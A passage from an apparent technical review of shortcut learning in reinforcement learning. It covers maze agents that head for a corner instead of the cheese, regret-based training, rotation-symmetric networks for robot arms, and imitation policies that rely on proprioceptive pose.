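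Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent by setting a single value in channel 55 to +5.5, which often made the mouse ignore the real cheese and go to the matching part of the maze. To measure this, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct route. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Because these averages are per move, the success rate for a whole route can be much lower. An agent with a probability of 0.647 at each move has only about a 1 percent chance of following a ten-move route without deviating.

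The edits worked less well for squares further from the route to the corner. Real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than any edit did, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

Another set of edits suggests that the attractions of the cheese and the corner are partly separate. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activity with and without the cheese. Subtracting the difference while the agent chose its moves made it much less likely to go for the cheese. They built a similar edit for the corner by comparing the original maze with a version in which a path led to the extreme top right. Adding that difference drew the agent towards the corner, and applying both edits at once produced both effects. But adding the cheese difference or subtracting the corner difference did little, so neither edit can both strengthen and weaken the attraction of its target.

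The cheese edit from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. The network apparently stores the cheese's position in the picture's coordinates, a world frame, rather than relative to the mouse.

Trinh and colleagues concluded that their CoinRun agent had no internal representation of the coin. This maze agent clearly represents the cheese, but the cheese and the corner have competing effects on its moves. The difference may come from training. The cheese's position varied within the 5 by 5 region, so the agent had to find it, while the coin was always at the end of the level.

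### Training on high-regret levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to prevent the failure by changing which levels the agent trains on. In their version, called Cheese in the Corner, the maze is 13 by 13 squares, each with a 25 percent chance of being a wall, and the mouse starts at a random place. The agent again sees the whole maze in a fixed frame, as three grids that mark the walls, the mouse and the cheese. The cheese is at a random place in a fraction α of the training levels, and in the rest it is in the usual corner, which is now the top left.

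The regret of a policy π in a level θ is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected reward, with later rewards discounted, and the maximum is over all policies π′. Suppose the cheese is 20 steps from the start and away from the corner. The best policy earns 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98. An agent that goes to the corner without touching the cheese and stays there earns nothing, so its regret is 0.98. If the cheese is in the corner, the same agent has almost no regret.

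Regret-based training uses this difference to find the rare informative levels. The simpler of the two methods stores 4,096 levels. It repeatedly generates new levels, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest estimates for training. If α is 1 percent, about 41 of the first 4,096 levels have the cheese at a random place. As long as the agent ignores the cheese, these levels tend to stay in the store and make up a growing share of the agent's training. Once the agent learns to go to the cheese, their regret falls and other levels can replace them. The second method, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of the stored levels. In the main experiments, it could change the walls or the mouse's starting place but not move the cheese.

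When Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected levels for low reward instead, about 80 percent of the stored levels in most runs were mazes with no route to the cheese. The regret-based methods quickly drop these mazes because mazes that can't be solved have zero regret.

They also prove a guarantee for ideal training. A policy that sees the whole level can in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum, its regret is at most ε in every level, and at most ε on average over any mixture of levels, however rare those levels were in training. The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see the whole level, because even the best single policy may then have some regret.

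With ordinary training, agents went to the corner unless at least about 10 percent of levels had the cheese at a random place. All the regret-based methods avoided this failure at 1 percent, and some did at lower percentages. The best combination, ACCEL with regret calculated exactly, avoided it at every nonzero percentage tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. The regret-based runs took about 80 minutes instead of 40, because the agent has to play extra levels to estimate its regret.

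Longer ordinary training doesn't seem to be a substitute for regret-based methods. In a related task called Cheese on a Dish, where the proxy is a dish that usually sits under the cheese, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training didn't match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

The 10 percent threshold is well above the 2 percent that sharply reduced the failure in CoinRun. Ordinary training in Cheese on a Dish needed only about 1 percent, so the threshold varies a lot between tasks. It also depends on how the proxy appears in the input. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had marked the dish in six grids to make it more prominent than the cheese. With only one grid for the dish, even ordinary training was fairly robust at low values of α.

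They also widened the region, but only in the fraction α of levels where the cheese could leave the corner. Ordinary training did badly at every region size, while the regret-based methods succeeded in some cases. Langosco and colleagues had varied the cheese's position within the region in every level, so how often the cheese leaves the corner matters as well as how far it can go.

### When regret-based training fails

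The simpler method can't help if the cheese is always in the corner, and it struggles when levels with the cheese elsewhere rarely turn up. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL's edits move the cheese, ACCEL prevented the failure even with α at zero. The designer still has to make the cheese's position editable, and the reward has to be correct in the unusual levels, which designers may have thought about least.

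Regret is also hard to estimate because the best possible reward is usually unknown. The practical estimator subtracts the agent's recent average reward in a level from the highest reward it has ever earned there. If the agent has never done well in a level, the estimate is low and the method may discard the level it needs. This happened in Keys and Chests, where the agent uses keys to open chests and can learn to collect more keys than it needs. The agent was unlikely to do well by chance in the informative levels, and ACCEL with this estimator did worse than ordinary training.

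In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) also found that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels. Their new measure, Maximised Negative Advantage, outperformed the existing ones. Combined with a new way of generating levels, it consistently beat earlier methods, especially in larger environments. They aimed to improve performance in new levels generally, so the results don't show directly whether the measure would stop an agent from going to the corner.

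Agents with good average scores could still fail when the cheese was in particular squares. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one agent from each training set-up in 122 copies of the same maze, with the cheese in a different square each time. More advanced methods and higher values of α produced agents that handled more of these positions, but some still failed at certain ones.

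## Robot policies with rotational symmetry built into the network

The repairs for the maze and CoinRun agents mostly changed the training levels, and the repairs for the Zelda and Atari agents changed the observations. A designer can also restrict the network itself, so that rotating the scene always rotates the policy's movements by the same angle. Charniak did this in a gridworld, and robotics researchers have done it for arms and walking robots, mainly to reduce the training data a robot needs. The restriction also prevents the policy from learning rules such as "always push east", whatever the training data.

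### Symmetric decision problems

A group is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, the inverse of each transformation, and the combined result of any two. Rotations of a picture by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group called C₄. The eight rotations by multiples of 45 degrees form C₈, and SO(2) contains rotations by every angle. Adding shifts in the plane to SO(2) gives SE(2), and adding reflections to SO(2) gives O(2).

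Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). In state s the agent takes action a, receives the reward R(s, a) and moves to state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′). Write gs and ga for the state and the action after a transformation g. The task is symmetric under a group if, for every g in it,

R(gs, ga) = R(s, a) and T(gs, ga, gs′) = T(s, a, s′).

Suppose a camera looks straight down at a table, with a robot's gripper at the centre of the picture. A block lies to the right of the gripper, and the task is to push it against a second block further right. The best action is a push of 2 cm to the right, or (2, 0). If the scene is rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise about the gripper, both blocks are above the gripper and the best action becomes (0, 2).

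Let Q*(s, a) be the expected total of discounted rewards if the agent takes action a in state s and acts perfectly afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) max Q*(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′, the maximum runs over next actions a′, and the discount γ is less than 1. Now define Q̄(s, a) = Q*(gs, ga), the value of the same situation after the turn. The Bellman equation for the turned situation is

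Q̄(s, a) = R(gs, ga) + γ Σ T(gs, ga, gs′) max Q*(gs′, ga′).

Writing the next states and actions as gs′ and ga′ only relabels them, because a turn pairs each state with exactly one turned state. By symmetry, R(gs, ga) = R(s, a) and T(gs, ga, gs′) = T(s, a, s′). By definition, Q*(gs′, ga′) = Q̄(s′, a′). So Q̄ satisfies the same equation as Q*. That equation has only one solution, so the optimal value is invariant, with Q*(gs, ga) = Q*(s, a).

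It follows that if a is a best action in s, then ga is a best action in gs. An optimal policy can therefore be equivariant, with π(gs) = gπ(s), but it doesn't have to be, because several actions may tie for best. For example, if identical blocks lie on all four sides of the gripper, the picture looks the same after a quarter turn. A policy that always picks the right-hand block isn't equivariant, because its choice doesn't turn with the picture. Choosing at random among the best actions restores the symmetry. Wang, Walters and Platt (2022) use this result in *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* to justify building rotational symmetry into the networks that control a robot arm.

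### Sharing weights across rotations

A network is equivariant if each of its layers is. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, write the condition as

K_g W = W L_g for every g,

where L_g transforms the layer's input and K_g its output. Averaging over the group turns any matrix into one that meets the condition:

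S(W) = (1/|G|) Σ K_g⁻¹ W L_g,

where |G| is the number of transformations.

In CartPole, for example, an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. A mirror image reverses the sign of all four inputs (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turning) and swaps the two actions. Suppose a single layer scores "left" with the weights w₁ and "right" with the weights w₂. After averaging, the weights for "left" are ½(w₁ − w₂) and those for "right" are the negatives of these. The layer now has four free weights instead of eight, and anything it learns about a pole falling to the right also applies to one falling to the left. Networks built this way learned faster than ordinary ones in CartPole, a grid world and Pong.

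For images, the method extends convolution. An ordinary convolutional layer slides a small filter across the picture, using the same weights everywhere. A rotation-equivariant layer also applies the filter in several orientations, with the same weights. With C₄, it records four responses at each place, one per orientation. Turning the picture by 90 degrees moves these responses to their new places and shifts each to the next orientation. At the end, the policy network converts the responses into a direction that turns with the picture, while a value network can take their maximum, which stays the same.

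Because the symmetry comes from the network's structure, researchers can check it before training by comparing the network's outputs for a picture and its rotated copy. *What Symmetry Buys a Learned Motion Planner* (2026) describes such tests, including negative controls, in which the check should fail.

### How position leaks into ordinary convolutional networks

Convolutional networks can recover absolute position from the zeros that designers usually add around the edge of an image. A filter that overlaps these zeros responds differently than it does in the middle of the image, and each later layer carries this difference further inward.

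Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, measured the effect in VGG16, a network trained to classify photographs. They froze the network and trained a small readout to predict each pixel's horizontal position from its features. The correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.742, and it fell to 0.381 when they removed the zero padding. A readout given the photographs directly reached only 0.012. With a deeper network, ResNet-152, the correlation was 0.987 even on completely black pictures, which contain no objects to indicate position. In VGG16, the readout predicted position much better from the last block of layers than from the first (0.657 against 0.101). *Position, Padding and Predictions* adds that border effects reach every region of the picture, and that zero padding encodes more position information than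 other common kinds of padding.

Many policy networks, like those of the Zelda agents, also end in dense layers, which can produce different actions for the same object in different places even if the convolutional layers treat it identically. Padding and dense layers together can explain how the pixel agent in the Atari experiments lost 88 percent of its performance when the picture shifted.

Padding does less damage to rotational symmetry. A border of zeros around a square picture looks the same after a quarter turn, so a network can use it to work out the distance to the edges but not which edge is the top. But an ordinary dense layer can break the symmetry. Mondal, Nair and Siddiqi (2020), in *Group Equivariant Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used equivariant convolutional layers but let the final layer learn whether to preserve the symmetry. After training agents on Pacman, they rotated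 the screen by a quarter turn and retrained only the final layer. The ordinary agent's score fell from 129 to 48.9 and the equivariant agent's from 125 to 99. The equivariant features remained useful, but this doesn't show that the original policy would have worked without retraining.

### A gripper-centred picture and a symmetric network

Wang, Walters and Platt use the observation frame to handle shifts and the network to handle rotations. The robot receives a depth image, which records distances instead of colours, centred on the gripper. The image's axes stay aligned with the robot's base even when the gripper turns. On the empty grid, this combination of a relative frame and a rotation-symmetric network excluded both "go to the corner" and "move only up or right". Unlike the rotated view in Simple Zelda, it doesn't need the agent's heading to vary during training.

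The robot controls its gripper's opening, horizontal movement, height and twist. Only the horizontal movement has to turn with the picture. In the version with a fixed list of actions, each horizontal coordinate can change by −2, 0 or 2 cm, which gives a 3 by 3 grid of moves. The network outputs a grid of values that turns with the picture. A quarter turn maps the grid of moves onto itself, but a 45-degree turn doesn't, so this version uses C₄. The version with continuous movements uses C₈.

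The first three simulated tasks were pulling one block until it touched another, picking up one of 11 objects, and opening a drawer. Objects started at random positions and orientations, and the robot earned a reward only when it succeeded. Wang, Walters and Platt compared their networks with ordinary convolutional networks that had slightly more weights. Some of the ordinary networks also trained on randomly cropped or shifted pictures, or with a contrastive objective, which encourages a network to produce similar features for different crops of the same picture. Every method started with demonstrations, 100 episodes in the version with listed actions and 20 in the continuous version.

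The learning curves show performance every 500 training steps, averaged over four runs. With discrete actions, the symmetric network learned faster and reached higher final performance in all three tasks. With continuous actions, only the symmetric network learned object picking and drawer opening, while it and one other method learned block pulling. Wang, Walters and Platt then gave all methods more guidance from demonstrations and added harder tasks, such as stacking blocks, putting a roof on a block, and sliding a block out of a corner to pick it up. Only the symmetric network solved the three hardest tasks.

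These results show that the symmetric network learns from less experience. They don't show that it avoids a shortcut, because the objects faced every direction in training, so a rule tied to one direction would have failed. A further experiment tests this more directly by giving the objects a fixed orientation in training and random orientations at test, much as the key in Simple Zelda was always on the left in training and on the right at test. Only the symmetric network handled the new orientations. Its advantage was smaller in a separate comparison where the orientation was fixed in both training and testing.

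C₈ guarantees the right behaviour only at multiples of 45 degrees from the training orientation. At other angles the network has to generalize in the ordinary way, but never by more than 22.5 degrees. Networks with C₈ generally did better than those with C₄, which did better than those with only half turns.

Wang, Walters and Platt also tried making only the actor or only the critic symmetric. Making the actor symmetric helped more in five of six experiments, and making both symmetric always worked best. This fits the CoinRun results, where the actor could follow its own shortcut because it chose moves without using the critic's output.

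### Which shortcuts each symmetry removes

The table assumes that the whole policy has the symmetry, including any inputs besides the picture.

| Symmetry | Examples of rules it excludes | Examples of rules it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts | "Go to this spot on the table" | "Keep pushing east" |
| Rotations about the centre of a fixed picture | "Keep pushing east", "go to the top right corner" | "Go to the centre of the picture" |
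| Shifts and rotations | "Go to this spot", "keep pushing east" | "Pass every object on its left" |
| Shifts, rotations and mirror images | All of the above | "Go to the red mark" |
| Left-right mirror image of a robot's body | "Drift to the left" | "Keep walking forward" |

Even a policy with all of these symmetries can rely on a visible landmark, because the landmark moves with the scene. If a drawer always stands beside a red mark in training, the policy can learn to reach for the mark. The agents that tracked the opponent's paddle in Pong had a shortcut of this kind.

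Built-in symmetry also does not help a policy handle changes outside its symmetry group. In *Symmetries Here and There, Combined Everywhere* (2026), a rotationally symmetric policy that had learned to trace letters could trace rotated letters but failed when the letters changed size or the robot's body was mirrored. Adding the corresponding symmetries fixed both failures.

### Augmentation instead of a symmetric network

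A designer can add transformed copies of the training examples instead of changing the network. If the designer rotates an image, the action must rotate with it. A small shift can leave the action unchanged if the gripper is visible and moves with everything else in the image. Shifted copies discourage rules tied to a place in the image. A rule such as "always push east" works equally well on all the shifted copies but fails on rotated ones.

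Wang, Walters and Platt therefore also tested ordinary networks with rotated copies added to the training data. The symmetric network still did better, even though the copies gave the ordinary networks examples of the same symmetry. They argue that an ordinary network has to learn the symmetry as well as the task, which takes more training and capacity, and that it still learns the symmetry only approximately.

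A symmetric network's advantage can be temporary. In *Equivariant Q Learning in Spatial Action Spaces*, Wang, Walters and colleagues (2021) trained robots to choose a position in the image and a gripper angle. In block stacking, the symmetric network beat ordinary networks trained with rotations. In bottle arrangement, it learned faster, but the ordinary networks reached a similar level. The cylindrical bottles looked the same from every side, so there was less to learn about rotation.

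The two approaches also work together. In *SEIL*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a robot to imitate a few demonstrations, using a gripper-centred picture, a network with rotation and mirror symmetry, and 64 randomly rotated copies of every example. Replacing the symmetric network with an ordinary one made performance significantly worse. The network's symmetry is exact only at the angles built into it, and random rotations can cover the angles in between.

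Walking robots have a different symmetry, between the left and right sides of the body. *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies* (2024) compared mirrored training examples with a mirror loss, which penalizes a policy for not mirroring its actions when the situation is mirrored. Across four tasks, including quadruped locomotion and handling objects with a robotic hand, mirrored examples worked best. But simply adding them to the data was ineffective, and the method needed a different update rule to keep learning stable.

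*Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a mirror loss with built-in symmetry on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 27 controlled joints. The robot had to follow commands for walking speed and direction. The table gives its average velocity error in simulation and how much its responses to mirrored situations differed.

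| Policy | Velocity error (cm/s) | Asymmetry (hundredths of a radian) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 16.43 | 30.84 |
| Ordinary networks with mirror loss | 13.91 | 8.18 |
| Symmetric actor, ordinary critic | 11.06 | 0 |
| Symmetric actor and critic | 9.85 | 0 |

The ordinary policy took steps of 0.13 metres with one foot and 0.25 metres with the other. Training with the mirror loss made the steps more even, but the robot still tended to veer left. A mirror-symmetric policy can't have a built-in preference for the left, and the symmetric policies' paths were generally mirror images. On the physical robot, the symmetric policy again followed commands more accurately than the alternatives.

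Neither of these walking studies compares a symmetric network with an ordinary network trained on mirrored examples for the same task. The humanoid results show that built-in symmetry can beat a mirror loss, but not whether well-designed augmentation with mirrored examples would do as well.

### Symmetry in diffusion policies

Many recent robots use diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and gradually refine them into a sequence of movements. *Equivariant Diffusion Policy* (Wang, Hart and colleagues, 2025) built rotational symmetry into this refinement process and raised average success on 12 simulated tasks by 21.9 percentage points. *SE(3)-Equivariant Diffusion Policy in Spherical Fourier Space* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to shifts and rotations in three dimensions. *SAVLA* (2026), a study of symmetric vision-language-action models, notes that the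 gains from *Equivariant Diffusion Policy* were substantial when training data were scarce.

The figure of 21.9 points overstates the effect of symmetry. It matches the gap between the ordinary policy, which scored 42.0 percent, and a symmetric version that scored 63.9 percent but also received a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene from four depth cameras. A symmetric version that used ordinary camera images scored 53.7 percent, 11.7 points above the ordinary policy.

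Fully symmetric diffusion policies are complicated to build. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Incorporating Symmetry in Diffusion Policy*, tested whether making only the vision encoder symmetric would be enough. The encoder is the part of the network that turns images into features. They trained on 100 demonstrations for each of the same 12 tasks, using images from a camera mounted on the gripper and actions expressed as relative hand movements.

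| Vision encoder | Average success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained from scratch | 46.7% |
| Symmetric under C₈, trained from scratch | 55.8% |
| Ordinary, pretrained on photographs | 57.3% |
| Pretrained, with averaging over eight rotations | 61.4% |

The last version makes an existing encoder symmetric without redesigning its layers. It runs the encoder on eight rotated copies of the picture, transforms the features back and averages them. This is the same idea as averaging a weight matrix over a group, applied to a whole network.

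The symmetric encoder trained from scratch gained 9.1 points and improved results in 11 of the 12 tasks. Part of this gain may come from its larger output, because it passed 1,024 numbers to the rest of the policy, compared with 64 for the ordinary encoder. Averaging a pretrained encoder over rotations gained 4.1 points and improved 7 tasks. Pretraining without any built-in symmetry gained 10.6 points, although this version also used different settings for the rest of the network.

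The part of the policy that generates movements remained an ordinary network. The policy also received the gripper's pose in the world frame, so it could still respond differently in different places. Wang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the symmetry only approximate, but they kept the pose because it contains useful information. Their results show that symmetric features help a robot learn from 100 demonstrations, but give little evidence about whether it would avoid a positional shortcut. Training took about twice as long as for the original diffusion policy.

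### When something breaks the symmetry

Rotating a tabletop scene about a vertical axis leaves gravity unchanged, since gravity points along that axis. Tipping the scene on its side would make a block resting on the table fall. A humanoid also has to treat "up" as special, but it is still left-right symmetric because mirroring its body leaves gravity pointing down.

A tilted camera breaks the symmetry in the picture even if the task is symmetric. When an object turns on the table, the camera sees a different side of it, and its size in the picture may change as parts of it move nearer or further away. Rotating the pixels instead produces a picture that no arrangement of objects on the table would give. A visible robot arm also breaks the symmetry because its base stays in place when the objects turn. Wang, Walters and Platt name both problems as limits of their method. Jia and colleagues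 avoid both by combining camera measurements into a set of 3D points, removing the arm, and drawing a new picture from directly above the gripper.

The asymmetry caused by the arm's limited reach is harder to remove. Rotating a reachable target halfway around the gripper may put it out of range or require a joint to bend too far. The task can also be asymmetric. If a robot has to bring a block to the north side of the table, going north is part of the task rather than a shortcut, but a rotation-symmetric policy can't learn to do it unless something in the observation marks north.

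Obstacles cause a similar problem if the policy can't observe them. In *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) placed fixed obstacles in a grid world but gave agents only their own coordinates and the goal's. Suppose moving right is safe in one place, but after a quarter turn the corresponding move up hits an obstacle. A strictly symmetric network must give both moves the same value, so its estimate is wrong for at least one of them. If the observation included the obstacles, they would turn with the rest of the scene and the symmetry would hold.

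Errors caused by a few obstacles could also affect decisions elsewhere, because the value of each state depends on the values of the states that follow. Chang and colleagues compare the real task with a symmetric version made by averaging its rewards and transitions over all rotations. If the averaging causes an error of at most δ in any single step, the optimal values of the two tasks differ by at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 could grow to 10 in the worst case.

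Their remedy is to use symmetry only where it holds. They train two models to predict what will happen next, one symmetric and one unrestricted. Where the predictions differ unusually strongly, the agent switches from its symmetric networks to ordinary ones. Without obstacles, this agent matched a strictly symmetric one. As the number of obstacles grew, the strictly symmetric agent's performance fell fastest, while the switching agent continued to do well.

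In the simulated robot tasks, the best approach depended on how closely the symmetry held. Strict symmetry gave the highest final scores for a swimming robot, whose task was almost exactly symmetric. It became unstable or failed when a robot arm had to reach a target position and orientation, because collisions and the arm's joints broke the assumed three-dimensional rotational symmetry. The switching method remained stable in that task by relying mostly on its ordinary networks, but it takes longer to train. Chang and colleagues say it offers little advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning when something like gravity breaks the symmetry almost everywhere.

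## Robot arms that memorise their own position

Most learned policies for robot arms, including the diffusion policies of Wang, Hu and colleagues, receive camera images and the robot's proprioceptive state, which is its joint angles or the pose of its hand. These readings are precise and always available, but they also indicate where the arm is, so the policy can use location as a proxy.

Such policies usually learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task, often hundreds of times, while software records the observation oₜ and the person's action aₜ at each moment t. Training then makes the recorded actions as likely as possible under the policy π, by minimizing

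−Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ).

This formula rewards predicting the person's next action, not finishing the task. Any input that helps predict that action lowers the loss, even if the person ignored it. Suppose a pen always lies on a table 80 cm high. In every demonstration, the hand comes down to about 80 cm and the gripper closes. The rule "close the gripper at 80 cm" then fits the demonstrations as well as "close the gripper around the pen", and it needs one number instead of an image.

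The pose remains informative when objects move around, because demonstrators steer towards them and the hand's path soon gives away where they are. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, measured how heavily simulated policies rely on this clue when their reading of an object's position is noisy. Suppose the pose predicts the object's position with error variance V, and the reading has noise variance s². The best estimate starts from the pose-based guess and moves towards the reading by the fraction

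α = V / (V + s²).

When fitting a nut onto a peg, diffusion policies trained with 12 mm of noise acted as if their pose located the nut to within about 6.5 mm. The formula gives α = 6.5² / (6.5² + 12²), or 0.23. Matching this value, the policies moved only 23 percent as much in response to a change in the reading as policies trained without noise.

This reliance on the pose causes trouble when the policy controls the robot. In a demonstration, the pose reflects what the person saw, but then it reflects only the policy's own earlier movements, so it adds no independent evidence about the object. Malili added a constant error to the position reading, and in all 15 policies that passed the experiment's checks, the hand shifted by more than the fraction α of that error. In a can-moving task, diffusion policies trained without noise always succeeded when given perfect readings, while those trained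 with 24 mm of noise succeeded 22 percent of the time. Noisier training also made the policies rely more on their pose, so the experiment can't show whether the noise itself or this reliance caused the failures.

### A pen on a table of a different height

In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe a test on a real robot. They fine-tuned π₀, a pretrained vision-language-action model, on about 300 demonstrations of picking up a pen and putting it in a holder. In every demonstration, the table was 80 cm high and the holder stood in the same place, while the pen's position varied within a small area. The policy's actions were relative hand movements. They then tested the policy with the table at 72 cm and at 90 cm, running 30 trials at each height.

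| Version | Successes at 72 cm | At 80 cm | At 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pose | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| With pose, height reading shifted to match the table | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| With pose, random errors added to the height | 24 | 30 | 11 |
| Without pose | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Without pose, two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The policy succeeded in every trial at the training height and in none at the other two. In the second version, the researchers shifted the height reading by the change in table height, which restored perfect performance. With the table at 72 cm, for example, adding 8 cm gives the policy the number it would have received at the same point above the training table.

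The edit identifies the cause because it changes only the height reading. The camera images of the lowered table were just as unfamiliar as before, and the arm had to reach just as far down. If either had caused the failure, correcting one number wouldn't have helped. The policy probably needed its cameras to find the pen, whose position varied, so the result doesn't mean that it ignored them. The edit isn't a practical repair, because someone has to measure the table, but it shows that a height reading isn't harmful in itself. The shifted reading gives the hand's height above the table instead of above a fixed origin, so the edit amounts to a change of frame.

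Adding random errors of up to 5 cm made the height reading less reliable, and the policy then coped fairly well with the lower table but poorly with the higher one. Both tables were outside the range the errors covered, and the higher one was further outside it.

Zhao and colleagues also collected new demonstrations at ten table heights from 75 to 84 cm, 30 at each. With wide-angle cameras, the resulting policy succeeded in 12 percent of trials at 72 and 90 cm, compared with 63 percent with random errors and 98 percent without the pose input. They conclude that pose inputs inherently limit generalization. But the test heights were also outside the new range, so the result is little evidence of how well varied demonstrations work within the heights they cover.

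A policy without pose input has to get the information it needs from the images. The ordinary wrist camera sits on top of the gripper and covers 87 by 58 degrees, which can leave the target out of view. Two cameras, one above the gripper and one below, each with a field of view of 120 by 120 degrees, raised the score on the 90 cm table from 17 to 29.

The researchers then moved things sideways, and the table below gives the success rates in 60 trials for each change. The pen policies used the wide-angle cameras, and the others used ordinary wrist cameras because the wide-angle ones didn't fit those robots.

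| Task | Change | With pose | Without pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | Table at 72 or 90 cm | 0% | 98% |
| Pen | Holder moved by 5 or 10 cm | 0% | 58% |
| Folding a shirt | One or both arms moved by 15 cm | 18% | 83% |
| Fetching a bottle with a whole-body robot | Refrigerator moved by 5 or 10 cm | 12% | 78% |

Removing the pose raised average success from 0 to 85 percent for height changes and from 6 to 64 percent for sideways changes. The last two tasks used 10,000 demonstrations, so a large dataset didn't prevent the problem when the layout hardly varied. Two other kinds of policy, an action-chunking transformer called ACT and a diffusion policy trained from scratch, showed the same pattern on the pen task.

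An ordinary evaluation would not have revealed this. In the training layouts, policies with and without pose did equally well on the real tasks, and they scored 93.8 and 94.5 percent, respectively, on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks.

Even without the pose, the robot could still get location information from a fixed overhead camera, because a moved pen holder appears in a new place in the image. Removing that camera raised success from 58 to 100 percent when the holder was moved by 5 or 10 cm, and from 0 to 80 percent when it was moved by 20 cm. Zhao and colleagues explain that the overhead images become unfamiliar when objects move, while the wrist cameras travel with the hand and can still get views like those in training. The policies without pose remained sensitive to the background, and moving the robot and its table to another part of the room could require further training.

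### Why relative hand movements carry over

Removing the pose helped only when the actions were relative hand movements. To see why, suppose the table and the hand both rise by a height h. The wrist cameras capture the same images, so a policy that receives only those images must produce the same output. The effect of that output depends on how it encodes the action.

If the output is an absolute hand position p*, the hand goes to the place that was right for the old table and misses by h. If the output is a hand movement Δp, the hand starts from p + h and ends at

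(p + h) + Δp = (p + Δp) + h,

which is the old destination raised by h, exactly where the hand should be.

Now suppose the output is a set of changes in joint angles, Δθ. The resulting hand movement also depends on the current angles θ. For small changes,

Δp ≈ J(θ) Δθ,

where the matrix J(θ), called the Jacobian, gives the distance and direction the hand moves for a small turn of each joint. Holding the hand higher requires different joint angles θ′, and J(θ′) generally differs from J(θ). The same joint changes therefore move the hand differently.

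For example, an arm might have a single 50 cm link that swings up and down, with a wrist that keeps the gripper pointing at the table. When the link is horizontal, turning it down by 0.1 radians lowers the hand by about 5 cm. When the link points 37 degrees upwards, the same turn lowers the hand by only 4 cm and moves it 3 cm forward. The policy could correct for this if it received the joint angles as input, but that input would again identify the hand's location.

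The pen experiment agreed with the derivation. All four action types gave perfect results at the training height. Relative hand movements succeeded in 98 percent of trials at new heights and 58 percent with a moved holder, while absolute hand poses, absolute joint angles and relative joint angles never succeeded in either test. Relative joint angles did worse than the derivation requires. The derivation shows that the movements will be inaccurate, but a policy that can see the result might still have corrected some of the errors.

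Other studies find that joint angles work well. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, compared action types in more than 13,000 trials on real robots. For their stronger type of policy, the average scores, including simulated tasks, were:

| Actions | Absolute | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| Hand pose | 71.9 | 82.9 |
| Joint angles | 79.6 | 88.0 |

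Relative actions did better than absolute ones in both rows, and joint angles did better than hand poses. In *From Foundation to Application*, however, relative hand and joint actions were almost equal, at 56.0 and 55.0 percent. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* also found them nearly equal on simulated kitchen tasks, and absolute actions did worst with every method it tested.

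These results are compatible with the pen experiment because the two studies tested different things. Feng and colleagues placed objects evenly over the same 6 by 6 grid in training and testing, so the robots mostly worked in familiar arm configurations. In that setting, joint commands have an advantage because the robot doesn't need to convert a hand pose into joint angles, a calculation that can become unstable. When Feng and colleagues trained on two different robots or adapted a pretrained model, hand poses narrowed the gap and sometimes outperformed joint commands.

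The reference point for relative actions also matters. If each action in a chunk is measured from the one before, errors add up, and Feng and colleagues prove that the worst-case error grows in proportion to the chunk's length. Measuring every action from the hand's pose at the start of the chunk avoids this. Nava, Montesinos and colleagues (2025), in *mimic-one*, add that this pose has to be the last one the robot observed, because the policy doesn't have the first commanded pose when it makes its prediction. With this reference pose, their robot hand put bread into a box in 93.3 percent of trials with unfamiliar tables and backgrounds. Versions with absolute actions or the wrong reference pose succeeded in no more than 56.7 percent.

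### Measuring from the start of the episode

A designer can also keep the pose but measure it from a different reference point. In *When Absolute State Fails*, Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) tested this on a robot that works behind the shelves of a convenience store. Two rails move its arm sideways and up and down. Its task is to grasp a fallen bottle and stand it upright on the shelf. The training data came from 2,500 demonstrations, about 70 hours in all, at many positions along the rails.

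Write sₜ for the position on the rails at time t, s₀ for the position at the start of the episode, and aₜ for the target position. The researchers compared three encodings:

- Absolute: the policy receives sₜ and outputs aₜ.
- Episode-relative: it receives sₜ − s₀ and outputs aₜ − s₀.
- State-free: it receives no rail position and outputs aₜ₊ₖ − sₜ for each step k of the chunk.

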